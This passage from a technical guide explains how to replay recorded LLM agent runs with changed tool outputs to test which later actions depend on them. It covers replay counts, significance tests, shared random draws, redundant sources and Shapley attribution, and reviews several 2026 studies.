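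The service may also treat an edited history differently from an unedited one. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 changes how one of its interfaces preserves the model's reasoning when a developer edits a conversation's prefix. If the edit made the service drop earlier reasoning from only the changed replays, that loss alone might change the agent's actions. The safest course is to submit both versions as newly assembled histories and check that each contains the same reasoning.

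### How many replays to run

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the output has no effect. In the example, 10 of the 20 replays contain a refund. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 replays from 20, and 202 of them give a split of 9 to 1 or wider in either direction. The p-value is therefore 202/184,756, or about 0.001.

Smaller sets can detect only near-total reversals:

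| Refunds, unchanged | Refunds, changed | Fall in the rate | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.37 to 0.92 | 0.001 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.39 to 1.00 | 0.008 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.00 to 0.83 | 0.21 |

With five replays of each kind, a single exception on each side makes a clear result inconclusive. The interval is more informative than the p-value because it shows the range of effects compatible with the data. In the last row, that range includes both no effect and a very large one, so it would be wrong to report that the refund doesn't depend on the record.

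Each interval in the table combines the Wilson intervals for the two rates being compared, which remain sensible for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. Shah uses Wilson intervals for single rates but bootstraps the difference, which means drawing many new samples from the observed runs and recalculating the difference each time. The bootstrap is misleading when one group has 5 refunds in 5 runs and the other has 0 in 5. Every new sample has the same rates as the original, so the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00, which suggests more certainty than ten runs can provide.

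The number of replays needed grows quickly as the effect gets smaller. These are approximate numbers for an 80 percent chance of getting a p-value below 0.05, if the agent pays in 90 percent of unchanged replays:

| True refund rate after the change | Replays needed of each kind |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7 |
| 50% | 24 |
| 70% | 72 |
| 80% | 219 |

Ten replays with the original tool output and ten with the changed one are a reasonable start if the change should make an action disappear altogether, but far too few if it only makes the action somewhat more or less likely. The experimenter should fix the number in advance, because adding replays until the p-value falls below 0.05 makes a false positive much more likely. A small first round can identify outputs worth testing further, but the final estimate should then come from fresh replays.

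### Testing several tasks and many actions

Replaying one run many times shows how much its actions vary, but not how much the effect of the change varies between tasks. If an agent depends completely on the shipping record in one task and not at all in nine others, 1,000 replays of the first task will give a precise estimate for that task but will be misleading about how often the agent depends on the record.

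For a claim about the agent in general, the experimenter should therefore calculate the difference separately for each task and treat the task as the unit. Comparing each task with itself also removes differences in difficulty between tasks. Canale and Soulis do this in ReplayRCA. They calculate confidence intervals by bootstrapping over tasks, keeping all the replays of one task together. To compare two models, they use a sign-flip test. If the models are equally good, each task's difference is as likely to favour one as the other, so they reverse the signs at random many times and count how often the average is as large as the observed one.

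McNemar's test serves the same purpose when each task has only one changed and one unchanged run. Luan and colleagues use it to compare repair methods on the same failed runs. The test uses only the tasks in which the two runs differ. Suppose that the refund appears only in the unchanged run in 9 of 40 tasks, only in the changed run in 1, and in both or neither in the other 30. If the change had no effect, each of the 10 tasks that differ would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would have a probability of 0.02.

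Adding tasks usually helps more than replaying the same ones more times. Canale and Soulis used 62 failed runs with five continuations of each kind, and their intervals extended about 10 points in each direction. They calculate that distinguishing two models whose true scores differ by 10 points would take about 84 runs.

Testing many actions also raises the chance of false positives. If none of the actions in the refund run depended on any output, independent tests of its ten pairs at the 0.05 level would still have up to a 40 percent chance of at least one false positive. Testing the 2,145 pairs in a 66-step run could produce about 107 false positives.

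Both teams apply Holm's correction. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. That p-value and all larger ones count as not significant. The procedure remains valid when the tests share the same replays, as they do here. None of the 78 comparisons between the 13 models in ReplayRCA was significant after the correction, so the ranking of the models is not reliable.

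The correction affects how many replays a test needs. For the ten pairs in the refund run, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.005. Five replays of each kind are too few, since even 5 against 0 gives 0.008, but with ten of each kind, 9 against 1 gives 0.001. For 2,145 pairs, the first threshold is about 0.000023, which ten replays of each kind can meet only with a complete reversal, 10 against 0. It's therefore better to choose a few important actions to test, such as payments and messages to customers, before running anything, and to treat differences in the others as leads for a second test.

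### ReplayRCA's control and the runs it keeps

Canale and Soulis call their version of the unchanged replay a paired placebo. For each replacement action that a model proposes, the software runs five continuations with the replacement and five with the agent's original action, all from the same step.

The control's result can differ a lot from step to step. In one of their runs, a late-delivery task failed because the agent had not sent a complete e-mail. The control, which restarted the agent with its own action, succeeded in none of five continuations from step 34, three of five from step 42, and one of five from step 43. A model that proposed a different refund at step 42 had no successes, so it scored −60 points against that step's control. Against the control from step 34, it would have scored zero. With only five continuations per step, though, much of the variation between the controls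 could be chance.

Before scoring any model, Canale and Soulis removed the unstable runs. The agents made 792 first attempts at tasks. Canale and Soulis repeated each clean failure twice and kept it if at least one repeat also failed, which left 78 failures. Adding 65 successful runs gave them 143 candidates. They then restored each run to just before the agent's first irreversible action, such as a refund or an e-mail, and let the agent continue five times with that action unchanged. They kept a failed run if at most one continuation succeeded, and a successful run if at least four did.

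This reduced the 143 candidates to 103: 62 failures and 41 successes. Continuations of the retained failures succeeded only 3.5 percent of the time on average, so a good repair had plenty of room to raise that rate.

The 3.5 percent figure probably underestimates the agents' real chance of recovery, because it comes from the same continuations the researchers used to choose which runs to keep. With only five continuations per run, a run with a true recovery rate of 30 percent would be kept 53 percent of the time and enter the average as 0 or 20 percent. When the researchers replayed the agents' own actions from randomly chosen steps of the same 62 runs, 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded. The change in starting points may explain some of the difference. Whatever the reason, an experimenter who used 3.5 percent as the control for every step would have credited the models with many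 recoveries that the agents make by themselves.

The selection also limits which failures the results describe. All 62 failures come from three small models, 41 of them from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When the researchers tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, they found only three repeatable ones in 210 attempts. None passed the filter, because the agent recovered in 60 to 80 percent of continuations. The scores therefore apply to mistakes that weaker agents make repeatedly and don't cover a stronger agent's occasional mistakes.

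A similar filter in a dependence test would keep only the runs in which the agent refunds $20 in at least four of five unchanged replays. The filter would make effects easier to detect, but it would discard runs in which the agent is undecided, where a single tool output may matter most. It would also discard runs in which the agent rarely gives the refund, so the test could miss outputs that discourage a refund.

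An alternative is to keep unstable runs and report them as such. *Before the Fall* compares how often an agent fails when it continues from a given step with how often it fails from the start. It classifies as unstable under replay 7 of 25 natural failures and 23 of 50 runs in which the researchers had slightly altered the agent's evidence, memory or tool arguments. A study that kept only stable runs would have excluded nearly half of the altered runs.

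### Sharing random numbers between replays

Much of the variation comes from the random draws used in sampling, so another way to reduce it is to use the same draws in a changed and an unchanged replay. If the two runs still differ, sampling luck can't explain the difference.

The Gumbel-max method makes this possible. For each candidate token, the software takes the natural logarithm of its probability and adds a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell. It then picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. The software can save the random numbers and reuse them after the probabilities change.

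Suppose the agent's next token decides between a refund and no refund, and the saved random numbers are 0.30 and 1.10:

| Record and probabilities | Total for refund | Total for no refund | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "8 days": 0.90 and 0.10 | −0.11 + 0.30 = 0.19 | −2.30 + 1.10 = −1.20 | Refund |
| "7 days": 0.85 and 0.15 | −0.16 + 0.30 = 0.14 | −1.90 + 1.10 = −0.80 | Refund |
| "2 days": 0.10 and 0.90 | −2.30 + 0.30 = −2.00 | −0.11 + 1.10 = 0.99 | No refund |

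The small change leaves the choice as it was, and the large one reverses it. With separate random draws, the "8 days" and "7 days" runs would make different choices 22 percent of the time. With shared draws they differ only 5 percent of the time, which is the difference between the two probabilities. Shared draws therefore let the experimenter detect a small effect with far fewer replays. The results come in matched pairs, so the experimenter should analyse them with McNemar's test instead of Fisher's.

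Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, apply the method to an agent that configures a simulated mobile network. They change the user's request rather than a tool output, then rerun the model on the new request with the same saved random numbers. The mobile network also has unrecorded randomness, such as changes in signal strength, so they train a neural network to infer which random conditions would have produced the recorded measurements. They then reuse those conditions in a simulator.

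To check the results, they ran the original network again with the new request and the same random seed. Over 100 test cases, the average error in predicted data speeds was 0.15 with the shared randomness and 0.28 when they ran the whole system again with new randomness. For delays, the errors were 0.35 and 0.52. These tasks are short, with one configuration, one set of measurements and one report, so the changed and unchanged runs have little chance to diverge.

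In a longer run, the benefit fades because the two texts soon differ in wording. Each saved random number is tied to a position in the text. If the unchanged agent writes "the parcel was 8 days late" and the changed one writes "the parcel was only 2 days late", the extra word moves everything after it by one place. The numbers that helped select "refund" in one run then help select a different word in the other. From there on, the two runs vary almost as if they used separate random numbers. This doesn't bias the estimate, because each run is still a valid sample from the model, but the experimenter loses most of the reduction in replays. Restarting the shared sequence at the start of each action would limit this loss, though the two runs may by then be taking different actions.

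The same applies to tools that fail at random. If one sequence of random numbers determines which calls fail, an extra lookup in the changed run uses up a number and changes which later calls fail. Deriving each number from the tool's name, its arguments and how many times the agent has made that call gives matching calls the same number in both runs.

Sharing random draws between replays also requires control over the server. If the server assigns random numbers by a request's place in the batch, fixing the seed is not enough, so Zhao and colleagues tie the numbers to the request itself. The model's probabilities must also be reproducible, because a rounding difference can reverse a close choice even when the draws are identical. Shah notes that a local model with a fixed seed repeats exactly when it handles one request at a time. This avoids both problems, but the replays must run one after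 another. If a hosted model exposes neither its seed nor its random numbers, the experimenter can only run more independent replays.

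## Deciding which later actions depended on the output

Replaying the refund run produces counts, such as a $20 refund in 9 of 10 unchanged replays and in 1 of 10 replays with the output changed to "2 days". To turn these counts into dependence labels, the experimenter must decide which part of an action to compare, how large a difference matters, and what to record when the replays are inconclusive.

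### Splitting an action into parts

Changing the shipping record alters what the e-mail announces but not whether the agent sends one. A single label for "the e-mail" would hide one of these results, so it helps to ask four questions about each action:

1. Did the agent take the action at all?
2. Which tool did it use? It might give store credit instead of a card refund.
3. Which arguments did it pass, such as the amount, the account or the text of a message?
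4. What state resulted? Two refunds of $10 leave the customer with the same money as one of $20, and a correct refund to a closed card leaves the customer with nothing.

The arguments of one call may also need separate labels. In *From Target Selection to Condition Reuse* (2026), a study of how models choose tool arguments, the model must produce a call with a candidate, an offer and a reservation number. The right candidate depends on a condition that the researchers change, but the offer does not. If a model changed both, a single label for the whole call would not show that changing the offer was a mistake.

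### A rule for the labels

The rule below compares the 95 percent interval for the difference between the changed and unchanged replays with a minimum effect of 0.30, or 30 percentage points. The experimenter sets this minimum before the experiment starts.

- The action is **dependent** if the whole interval lies beyond the minimum effect, in either direction.
- It is **not shown to be dependent** if the whole interval lies between −0.30 and 0.30.
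- It is **undetermined** in all other cases, including those where halted runs or made-up tool replies could have decided the result.

Here are the labels for the refund run, with made-up figures. Each pair gives the count out of ten for the unchanged replays, then for the changed ones. For simplicity, all three sets of unchanged replays have the same counts.

| Changed output | Refund | E-mail |
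|---|---|---|
| Order record: price "$60" for "$40" | Paid at all: 9 and 9, undetermined. Amount is $20: 9 and 0, dependent | Sent: 10 and 10, not shown to be dependent. Announces $20: 9 and 0, dependent |
| Policy page: limit "10 days" for "5 days" | Paid at all: 9 and 0, dependent. Amount is $20: 9 and 0, dependent | Sent: 10 and 10, not shown to be dependent. Announces $20: 9 and 0, dependent |
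| Shipping record: "2 days" for "8 days" | Paid at all: 9 and 1, dependent. Amount is $20: 9 and 1, dependent | Sent: 10 and 10, not shown to be dependent. Announces $20: 9 and 1, dependent |

The first cell shows why the rule needs an "undetermined" class. The agent paid a refund equally often at both prices, but the interval runs from −0.32 to 0.32, so an effect slightly above the minimum is still possible. If the agent had paid 18 refunds in 20 replays at each price, the interval would run from −0.21 to 0.21, and the label would be "not shown to be dependent".

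A minimum effect of 0.30 is coarse, but ten replays can't support a much smaller one. Even if every replay of both kinds contains the action, it takes 16 of each kind to rule out effects above 0.20, and 35 to rule out effects above 0.10. If the action is a payment or a deletion, the smaller limit may be worth the extra replays.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) suggests a similar threshold for deciding whether earlier statements support a later one. Removing the earlier statements must lower the probability of the later one by at least a fixed amount. Mahale adds a lower bound for any such threshold. If the server makes unchanged replays differ by some amount, the experimenter shouldn't report a smaller difference as an effect.

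### Why a null result doesn't prove independence

"Not shown to be dependent" applies only to the change tested, for one agent at one step. A different replacement might have had an effect. For example, an agent may still issue a refund when the replacement is "7 days" but not when it is "2 days".

Effects can also cancel, and more replays wouldn't reveal it. In some runs of Mahale's four-step model, the retrieval's direct and indirect effects canceled exactly, but the exact zeros disappeared when Mahale gave the two routes unequal weights. Partial cancellation needs a less precise balance and can still push an effect below the minimum.

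The most common reason may be that the agent got the same information elsewhere. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that documents retrieved for one query tend to overlap, so an agent that searches the web will often read the same fact several times.

### When two sources carry the same fact

Suppose the customer writes in their first message that the parcel was "8 days late", and the shipping record shows the same delay. The experimenter then needs four kinds of run, all restarted from the beginning because the customer's message comes before the agent's first action.

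| Customer's message | Shipping record | Runs with a $20 refund |
|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 8 days | 9 of 10 |
| 8 days | 2 days | 7 of 10 |
| 2 days | 8 days | 8 of 10 |
| 2 days | 2 days | 0 of 10 |

Changing the shipping record alone lowers the refund rate by 0.20, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.51, so the label is "undetermined". Changing the message alone lowers it by 0.10. Changing both lowers it by 0.90, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.98, so the experimenter should record that the refund depends on the two sources together. It would be wrong to record the refund as independent of the shipping record or as dependent on that record alone.

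When several sources hold the same information, changing them one at a time can hide the agent's dependence on them. *MeClear* (2026), which looks for harmful entries in an agent's memory, proves this for a simple case in which any one of several redundant memories is enough to cause the harm. Deleting one memory leaves at least one other in place, so every memory has a measured effect of zero, however large the harm they cause together. Jiang and colleagues likewise say that alternative sources need to be changed together.

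In the two middle rows of the table, the agent reads sources that contradict each other, so these results need careful interpretation. The 7 refunds out of 10 partly measure whether the agent believes the customer or the shipping system when they disagree, and they did not disagree in the recorded run. Blanking a figure instead of changing it avoids the contradiction, but the agent may then react to the missing data in the ways described earlier.

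Repetition can also affect wording without affecting the decision. *GraphEcho* (2026) tested how models judge claims when the same evidence reaches them by several paths. When the evidence conflicted, repeating the support didn't change how often Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini judged the claim supported, though both gave the claim a higher probability. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B shifted strongly toward "supported". In the refund run, a second copy of "8 days" might leave the payment unchanged but make the e-mail sound more certain.

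To find redundant sources, the experimenter can search the prefix for the original value and for other forms of it, such as a delivery date of 9 June. This won't find outputs that support the same action for different reasons. Suppose the agent refuses a refund because the parcel was only 2 days late and also because the policy page excludes sale items. The agent grants the refund only if both outputs are changed, but searching for the contents of one won't find the other because they have no words or facts in common.

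*DoVer*, which describes a method for debugging teams of agents, reports a related problem. Several interventions could each repair the same failed run, so there was often no good way to single out one step as the cause of the failure.

### Backup sources that the recorded agent never opened

A redundant source can also be missing from the recorded run. Suppose the customer's message contains no figure, and the recorded agent reads "8 days" in the shipping record and pays the refund. When the record is changed to "2 days", the replayed agent opens the courier's tracking page, finds "8 days" there, and pays anyway. The refund rate hardly changes, and you can't find the reason by searching the recorded prefix, because the recorded agent never opened the tracking page.

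*FOCUS* (2026), a method for shortening agents' histories, uses this behaviour. It treats a passage as having little value if the agent can easily get its content again, for example with one extra call. That is sensible for saving space, but if the agent can reread a record and issue the same refund after one reading is removed, the refund may still depend entirely on the parcel being late.

A second round of replays can test this by also changing the tracking page to show "2 days". If 9 of 10 agents paid in the first round and 1 of 10 pays in the second, the decision to pay depended on the fact, and the tracking page served as a backup source for it.

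The experimenter may have to repeat this several times, because an agent that finds "2 days" on the tracking page may query the database next. If the underlying data exist in only one place, changing them there, as described earlier, prevents the agent from getting the original value from any of these sources.

### Dividing a joint effect with the Shapley value

Changing the message and the record together shows that the refund depends on the two combined, but not how much each contributes. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a group's result among its members, can divide the effect between them. It adds the sources one at a time, measures how much each raises the refund rate when added, and averages each source's results over all possible orders.

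Let v be the refund rate when the listed sources say "8 days" and the others say "2 days". With R for the record and M for the message, the table above gives

v(none) = 0, v(R) = 0.8, v(M) = 0.7, v(R, M) = 0.9

If the record joins first, it raises the rate from 0 to 0.8. If it joins after the message, it raises the rate from 0.7 to 0.9. The calculation for the message works the same way:

Record: ½ × (0.8 − 0) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.5

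Message: ½ × (0.7 − 0) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.4

The shares add up to the total effect of 0.9, while the separate effects of 0.2 and 0.1 add up to only 0.3.

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses the method to divide credit among a summary's source documents, because the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. Among them, the shares must add up to the whole, sources that always contribute equally must get equal shares, and a source that never contributes must get nothing. In *MeClear*'s example, each redundant memory gets an equal share of the harm because each is equally likely to be added first.

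Shah tested the method on the opposite kind of interaction, using a constructed process that fails only if two steps both go wrong. The Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant step. They added up to 0.909, and the correct total was 0.91.

The correct total implies that each step goes wrong 30 percent of the time when the software redraws it. The process always fails when both steps are held at their bad values, and it fails 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the time when both are redrawn. The total effect is therefore 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, or 0.455 per step. Redrawing only one step, with the other held at its bad value, lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.3. Each step then seems to have an effect of 0.70, for a total of 1.40. Shah found the same kind of overcounting in the tool's single-step estimates. The test is good evidence that the arithmetic works,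 but it used a small synthetic process in which the software redrew steps, with no language model and no changed tool outputs.

Shapley shares don't show whether either source is enough alone or both are needed. Suppose a different agent pays the refund in 9 of 10 runs when both sources say "8 days", in 1 of 10 when only the record does, and in none when only the message does. The shares are again 0.5 for the record and 0.4 for the message, although this agent needs both sources and the first agent needed only one.

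The interaction, v(R, M) − v(R) − v(M) + v(none), separates the two cases. It is −0.6 for the first agent, which is a sign of redundancy, and +0.8 for the second, which needs both sources. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) uses a related measure from information theory to compare search systems, but there a positive value means redundancy.

A share can also mislead about what happened in a particular run. The customer's message gets 0.4 even if the recorded agent relied only on the shipping record and would have used the message only if the record had disagreed. *SkillShapley* (2026), which assigns values to the steps of written instructions for agents, warns of another distortion. Removing a step from the middle of a tightly linked process may stop everything after it, so the step gets a large share whether or not its content was useful. Deleting the order record could have this effect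 if the agent needs the order number for every later call.

The experimenter usually doesn't need the shares to assign a label, because the four kinds of run already show whether the refund depends on either source alone or on both together. Shares are useful for ranking many sources or dividing responsibility among them.

### Testing the procedure on agents with known dependencies

A mistake anywhere in the procedure can produce wrong labels that look plausible. For example, the changed output may never reach the agent, or the software that compares actions may miss a changed amount. Ordinary runs can't reveal these mistakes, because nobody knows the right labels. *TRACE* (2026), which traces agents' errors back to the faulty part of their context, used simulated runs with known faults because its production logs had no such labels and labelling them by hand would have been expensive and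 subjective.

For the refund run, the experimenter can write small programs that make the same tool calls as the agent but decide on the refund by a fixed rule. The procedure should then recover these labels when it changes the delay to "2 days":

| Rule for paying the refund | Record changed | Message changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record shows more than 5 days | Dependent | Not dependent | Dependent |
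| Either source shows more than 5 days | Not dependent | Not dependent | Dependent |
| Both sources show more than 5 days | Dependent | Dependent | Dependent |
| The customer complained | Not dependent | Not dependent | Not dependent |
| A random draw, which pays in 60 percent of runs | Not dependent | Not dependent | Not dependent |

Here "not dependent" is a known fact about the program, so the procedure passes if it returns "not shown to be dependent". An answer of "undetermined" means the procedure needs more replays. For the random program, ten replays of each kind will nearly always be too few to settle the label, but the procedure should very rarely return "dependent". Making the other programs ignore their rules in a tenth of runs would imitate some of a language model's variation.

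Such programs don't retry failed calls, notice odd values or rephrase their e-mails, so the experimenter should also plant dependencies in a real model. An instruction such as "decide only from the shipping record" isn't enough, because the model may not follow it. Two arrangements give more certainty:

- For a known dependence, the shipping record contains a new random eight-digit code in every run, and the payment tool requires it. The agent can't guess the code, so if the right code appears in the refund call, that argument depends on the record.
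- For a known absence of dependence, the software changes an output but withholds it from the model and from every later tool. Any "dependent" label is then a false positive.

Shah includes synthetic processes with known causes in the tool's regression tests, which developers rerun after changing the code. One has three steps, and only the middle one matters. Mahale worked out the correct values for the four-step model by hand before running any estimator. Tests with planted causes are informative only if a faulty procedure would give the wrong answer. Mahale removed an earlier check that could never have failed, because it calculated one effect by subtracting two others and then confirmed that the difference matched.

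### What the replays cost

If the experimenter runs ten continuations with each output changed and ten with it unchanged, a run with 20 tool outputs needs 20 × (10 + 10) = 400 continuations. If the outputs are spread evenly through the run, the average continuation covers about half of it, so the total work is about the same as 200 complete runs.

Testing for redundancy takes far more replays than changing one output at a time. Twenty outputs form 190 pairs, and running ten replays for each pair, with both outputs changed, would add 1,900 continuations. Computing exact Shapley values requires testing all 1,048,576 combinations of changed and unchanged outputs.

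Several methods avoid running all the combinations. Shah adds the steps in randomly chosen orders and stops when the budget runs out. *SkillShapley* saves the result for each combination and reuses it. Shah doesn't reuse results, because reusing a noisy one makes the estimates agree and look more certain than they are. *PRISM* (2026) is a method for deciding which tools an agent should be allowed to use. It defines a tool's necessity relative to the other tools available. It tests some combinations and trains a model to predict whether the agent would succeed with the rest.

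Single changes sometimes give a ranking similar to the Shapley ranking for much less work. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compared the two methods on teams of agents, measuring each agent's contribution instead of each source's. Removing one agent at a time gave rankings with an average correlation of 0.82 with the Shapley rankings, but replacing one agent's model at a time gave only 0.63. Even when the correlation is high, single changes can miss a redundant pair because both members score near zero.

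### How rare measurable effects may be

If most outputs have little effect on an action, most of the 400 continuations will produce null results. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026), an audit of individual decisions, gives some idea of how common this might be. Zhang ran the model Qwen2.5-7B on 50 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. At each decision, Zhang continued the run at least three times with the agent's own action and at least three times with each of four alternatives drawn from the same model, then measured the effect as the difference in success rate.

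The estimated effect was non-zero at 30.5 percent of the 1,768 decisions for which the model produced four valid alternatives. At the other 266 decisions, or 13.1 percent of those tested, it didn't produce enough alternatives, so Zhang left the effect undefined. For Llama-3.1-8B, the effect was undefined at 26.8 percent of decisions and non-zero at 38.3 percent of the rest. The decisions with undefined effects aren't a random sample. With Qwen, they were mostly ones where the model was already confident of its action.

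The 30.5 percent figure counts any difference from zero, even one that a single run could produce by chance. A later version of the paper reports that only 24 of the 1,768 decisions, or 1.4 percent, met the stricter standard of a 95 percent interval that excluded zero.

The estimates of zero effect are just as uncertain. At 1,184 decisions, every continuation failed, whether it used the agent's own action or an alternative. An action with a true success rate of 63.2 percent would still fail three times in a row 5 percent of the time, so these results rule out only very large effects. Zhang later chose 172 decisions and ran each action 16 times. Of the 105 decisions that had previously shown zero effect, 31 now had a non-zero estimate. None of those 31 estimates was clearly different from zero, and only three in the whole set were.

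The audit shows that small numbers of replays leave most effects unresolved in a setting where the outcome was often the same whatever the agent did. It therefore doesn't establish what share of decisions matter. It also can't be used to estimate how often later actions depend on tool outputs, because it changed the agent's own actions instead and measured only final success.

When few pairs are truly dependent, false positives make up a larger share of the "dependent" labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs are truly dependent, and an experimenter calls a pair dependent whenever its uncorrected p-value is below 0.05. A test that finds 80 percent of the true cases yields 40 correct labels and about 48 false ones from the other 950 pairs, so more than half of the "dependent" labels would be wrong. Requiring the whole interval to exceed a minimum effect greatly reduces the number of false labels,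 but it also leaves more pairs labeled "undetermined."

A random sample of pairs will therefore contain few dependent ones. Someone who needs 50 examples of dependence might have to test 1,000 pairs, or choose runs in which the task makes dependence likely and say that the sample is not representative.

### Spending a limited budget

The simplest way to reduce the number of replays is to start from the actions that matter. If only the refund is in question, the experimenter can skip outputs that arrived after it. The experimenter can also treat repeated reads of the same page as one source and change them all at once. *Fair Document Valuation* similarly reduces computation by grouping documents into clusters before calculating Shapley values.

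Changing several outputs together can quickly rule out many of them. At 20 continuations per test, testing 20 outputs one at a time takes 400 continuations. Testing them in four groups of five takes 80, and if only one group has an effect, testing its five members separately takes another 100, for a total of 180. Group changes also detect redundancy between members of the same group, which single changes miss. But they can miss effects that cancel out, and five altered outputs are more likely to contradict one another or make the agent suspicious. Each replay also has to restart at the group's earliest output, and the agent may then never make some of the later calls whose outputs were to be changed.

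Liu and Li (2026) describe a variant called ContextCite in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a survey of the resources agents' steps use and what those steps contribute. ContextCite removes random combinations of passages and fits a simple formula to estimate each passage's contribution. Liu and Li note that removing combinations can reveal redundancy that single removals miss. But the formula adds up separate contributions, so the experimenter still has to compare single and joint changes to see which passages are redundant.

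Another option is to run a few replays for every output, then use the remaining replays on the most promising outputs. A ranking from so few replays can be unreliable, though. In Zhang's audit, a ranking of decisions from three replays had a correlation of 0.06 with an independent ranking from 16. Even between two independent rankings from 16 replays, the correlation was only 0.33.

Predicting which outputs are worth replaying takes even less computation. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) presents a predictor called BranchPoint-Latent, which represents a recorded run as a network of events, such as messages, tool calls and memory entries. For each event it calculates 13 features, including how central the event is in the network, how new its content is and how uncertain the model seemed. It uses these features to rank the events by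 how much removing each one would probably change the run. The predictor learns from runs that have already been replayed, but it ranks the events in a new run in milliseconds, without any replays.

Cha and colleagues tested it on 163,815 events from 37 families of runs. They measured the share of high-effect events that each method found with five choices per run:

| Method | Replays per run before choosing | Share found |
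|---|---|---|
| Last five events | 0 | 0.29 |
| Five random events | 0 | 0.45 |
| Most central events | 0 | 0.65 |
| Simpler, linear version of the predictor | 0 | 0.73 |
| BranchPoint-Latent, on families it had not trained on | 0 | 0.93 |
| Choosing by actual replays | 11.8 | 0.91 |

The last two rows come from separate evaluations, and the method of choosing central events scored 0.65 in one and 0.74 in the other, so the rows don't show that prediction beats replay. Cha and colleagues say that actual replays do better when the budget is large.

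The setting was also easier than the refund run. About 42 percent of events counted as having a high effect, so even random choices found many of them. The replays were deterministic and only removed events. In the refund run, a substitution changes an event's content, and the agent's responses vary. Most of the runs were adapted from question-answering, summarization and programming datasets. On runs produced by a small live model, the predicted and measured effects had an average rank correlation of 0.55, which is high enough to help choose what to test first but too low to replace testing.

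Untrained signals did much worse in Zhang's audit. The median rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.11 for scores from a second model that judged each step and 0.02 for scores based on the agent model's own word probabilities. Noisy measurements may explain part of this weakness, but the comparison still suggests that a predictor should be trained on replays of the same kind of agent and the same kind of change.

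We don't know whether later actions depended on the outputs that the predictor passed over, because those outputs are untested. To check for missed dependencies, the experimenter can use part of the budget to test a random sample of them. In a run with 20 outputs, testing the five highest-ranked and three chosen at random from the other 15 takes 160 continuations. If later actions depended on any of those three, the predictor has probably missed others too, and the remaining 12 are worth testing.

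## Two published studies that changed outputs one at a time

In two studies from the summer of 2026, researchers changed single tool outputs thousands of times. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues deleted documents from a search agent's results. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues replaced the close-up images that models request when they answer questions about a picture. Both teams measured how these changes affected scores, so readers who want dependence labels have to work out which labels the scores justify.

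### Deleting documents from a search agent's results

The agent in *Bridge Evidence* is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that can search Wikipedia up to four times before it answers. Each search returns up to ten paragraphs, which the researchers call documents. They used 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions usually require facts from two articles. They kept only questions whose supporting articles all appeared in the first 50 results of a keyword search, so that the agent had a fair chance of finding them.

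For each document the agent read, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues went back to the search that returned it, removed it, left the other documents in place and let the agent continue. They compared the new run with the recorded one in three ways:

- **Answer:** the recorded answer's F1 minus the new answer's F1. F1 measures, from 0 to 1, how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.
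- **Next query:** the recorded query's retrieval score minus the new query's. The score, also from 0 to 1, is higher when the supporting documents appear near the top of the results.
- **Turns:** the number of turns in the new run minus the number in the recorded run.

A positive value always means that the document helped. The researchers rescaled each value to run from 0 to 1 between the lowest and highest values in their data, then added the three. The first two values ranged from −1 to 1 and the third from −2 to 3, which gives

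score = (Δanswer + 1)/2 + (Δquery + 1)/2 + (Δturns + 2)/5

A document whose deletion changes nothing scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues count a document as having helped the agent if it scores even slightly above 1.4.

Under this rule, the three effects can offset each other. An extra turn adds 0.2 to the score, the same as a 0.4 drop in the answer's F1. If deleting a document improves the answer's F1 by 0.3 but makes the agent take an extra turn, the document scores 1.45 and counts as helpful, although the agent answered better without it. The amount an extra turn adds also depends on the most extreme runs. If no deletion had added more than two turns, an extra turn would have added 0.25 and the zero point would have been 1.5. The researchers don't explain how they score the next query when one of the runs answers instead of searching again.

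### Where the 35.7 percent comes from

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also gave each document and its question to a model with no search history, and measured how much the document improved the model's answer. Combining the two measurements gives four groups:

| | Deletion score above 1.4 | Deletion score 1.4 or below |
|---|---|---|
| Document helps when read alone | 262 (1.1%) | 508 (2.2%) |
| Document doesn't help when read alone | 8,331 (35.7%) | 14,221 (61.0%) |

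They call the 8,331 documents in the lower left "bridge evidence" because these seem to help only by affecting what the agent does next. The rank correlation between the two measurements is −0.026, which is close to no relationship.

The 35.7 percent figure adds little to that correlation. Only 3.30 percent of the documents helped when read alone, and 36.85 percent had a deletion score above 1.4. If the two measurements were unrelated, the bridge group would contain 0.967 × 0.3685 = 35.63 percent of the documents, and it actually contains 35.72 percent. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point this out. They had also decided in advance that the group should contain at least 20 percent of the documents, but a random deletion score would meet that threshold if it exceeded 1.4 for more than 21 percent of documents.

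They repeated the analysis using the rankings of two search programs in place of the model that read each document alone. The bridge group held 27.2 percent of the documents, compared with the 27.1 percent expected under independence. This check covers only the 9,600 cases in which the two programs agreed.

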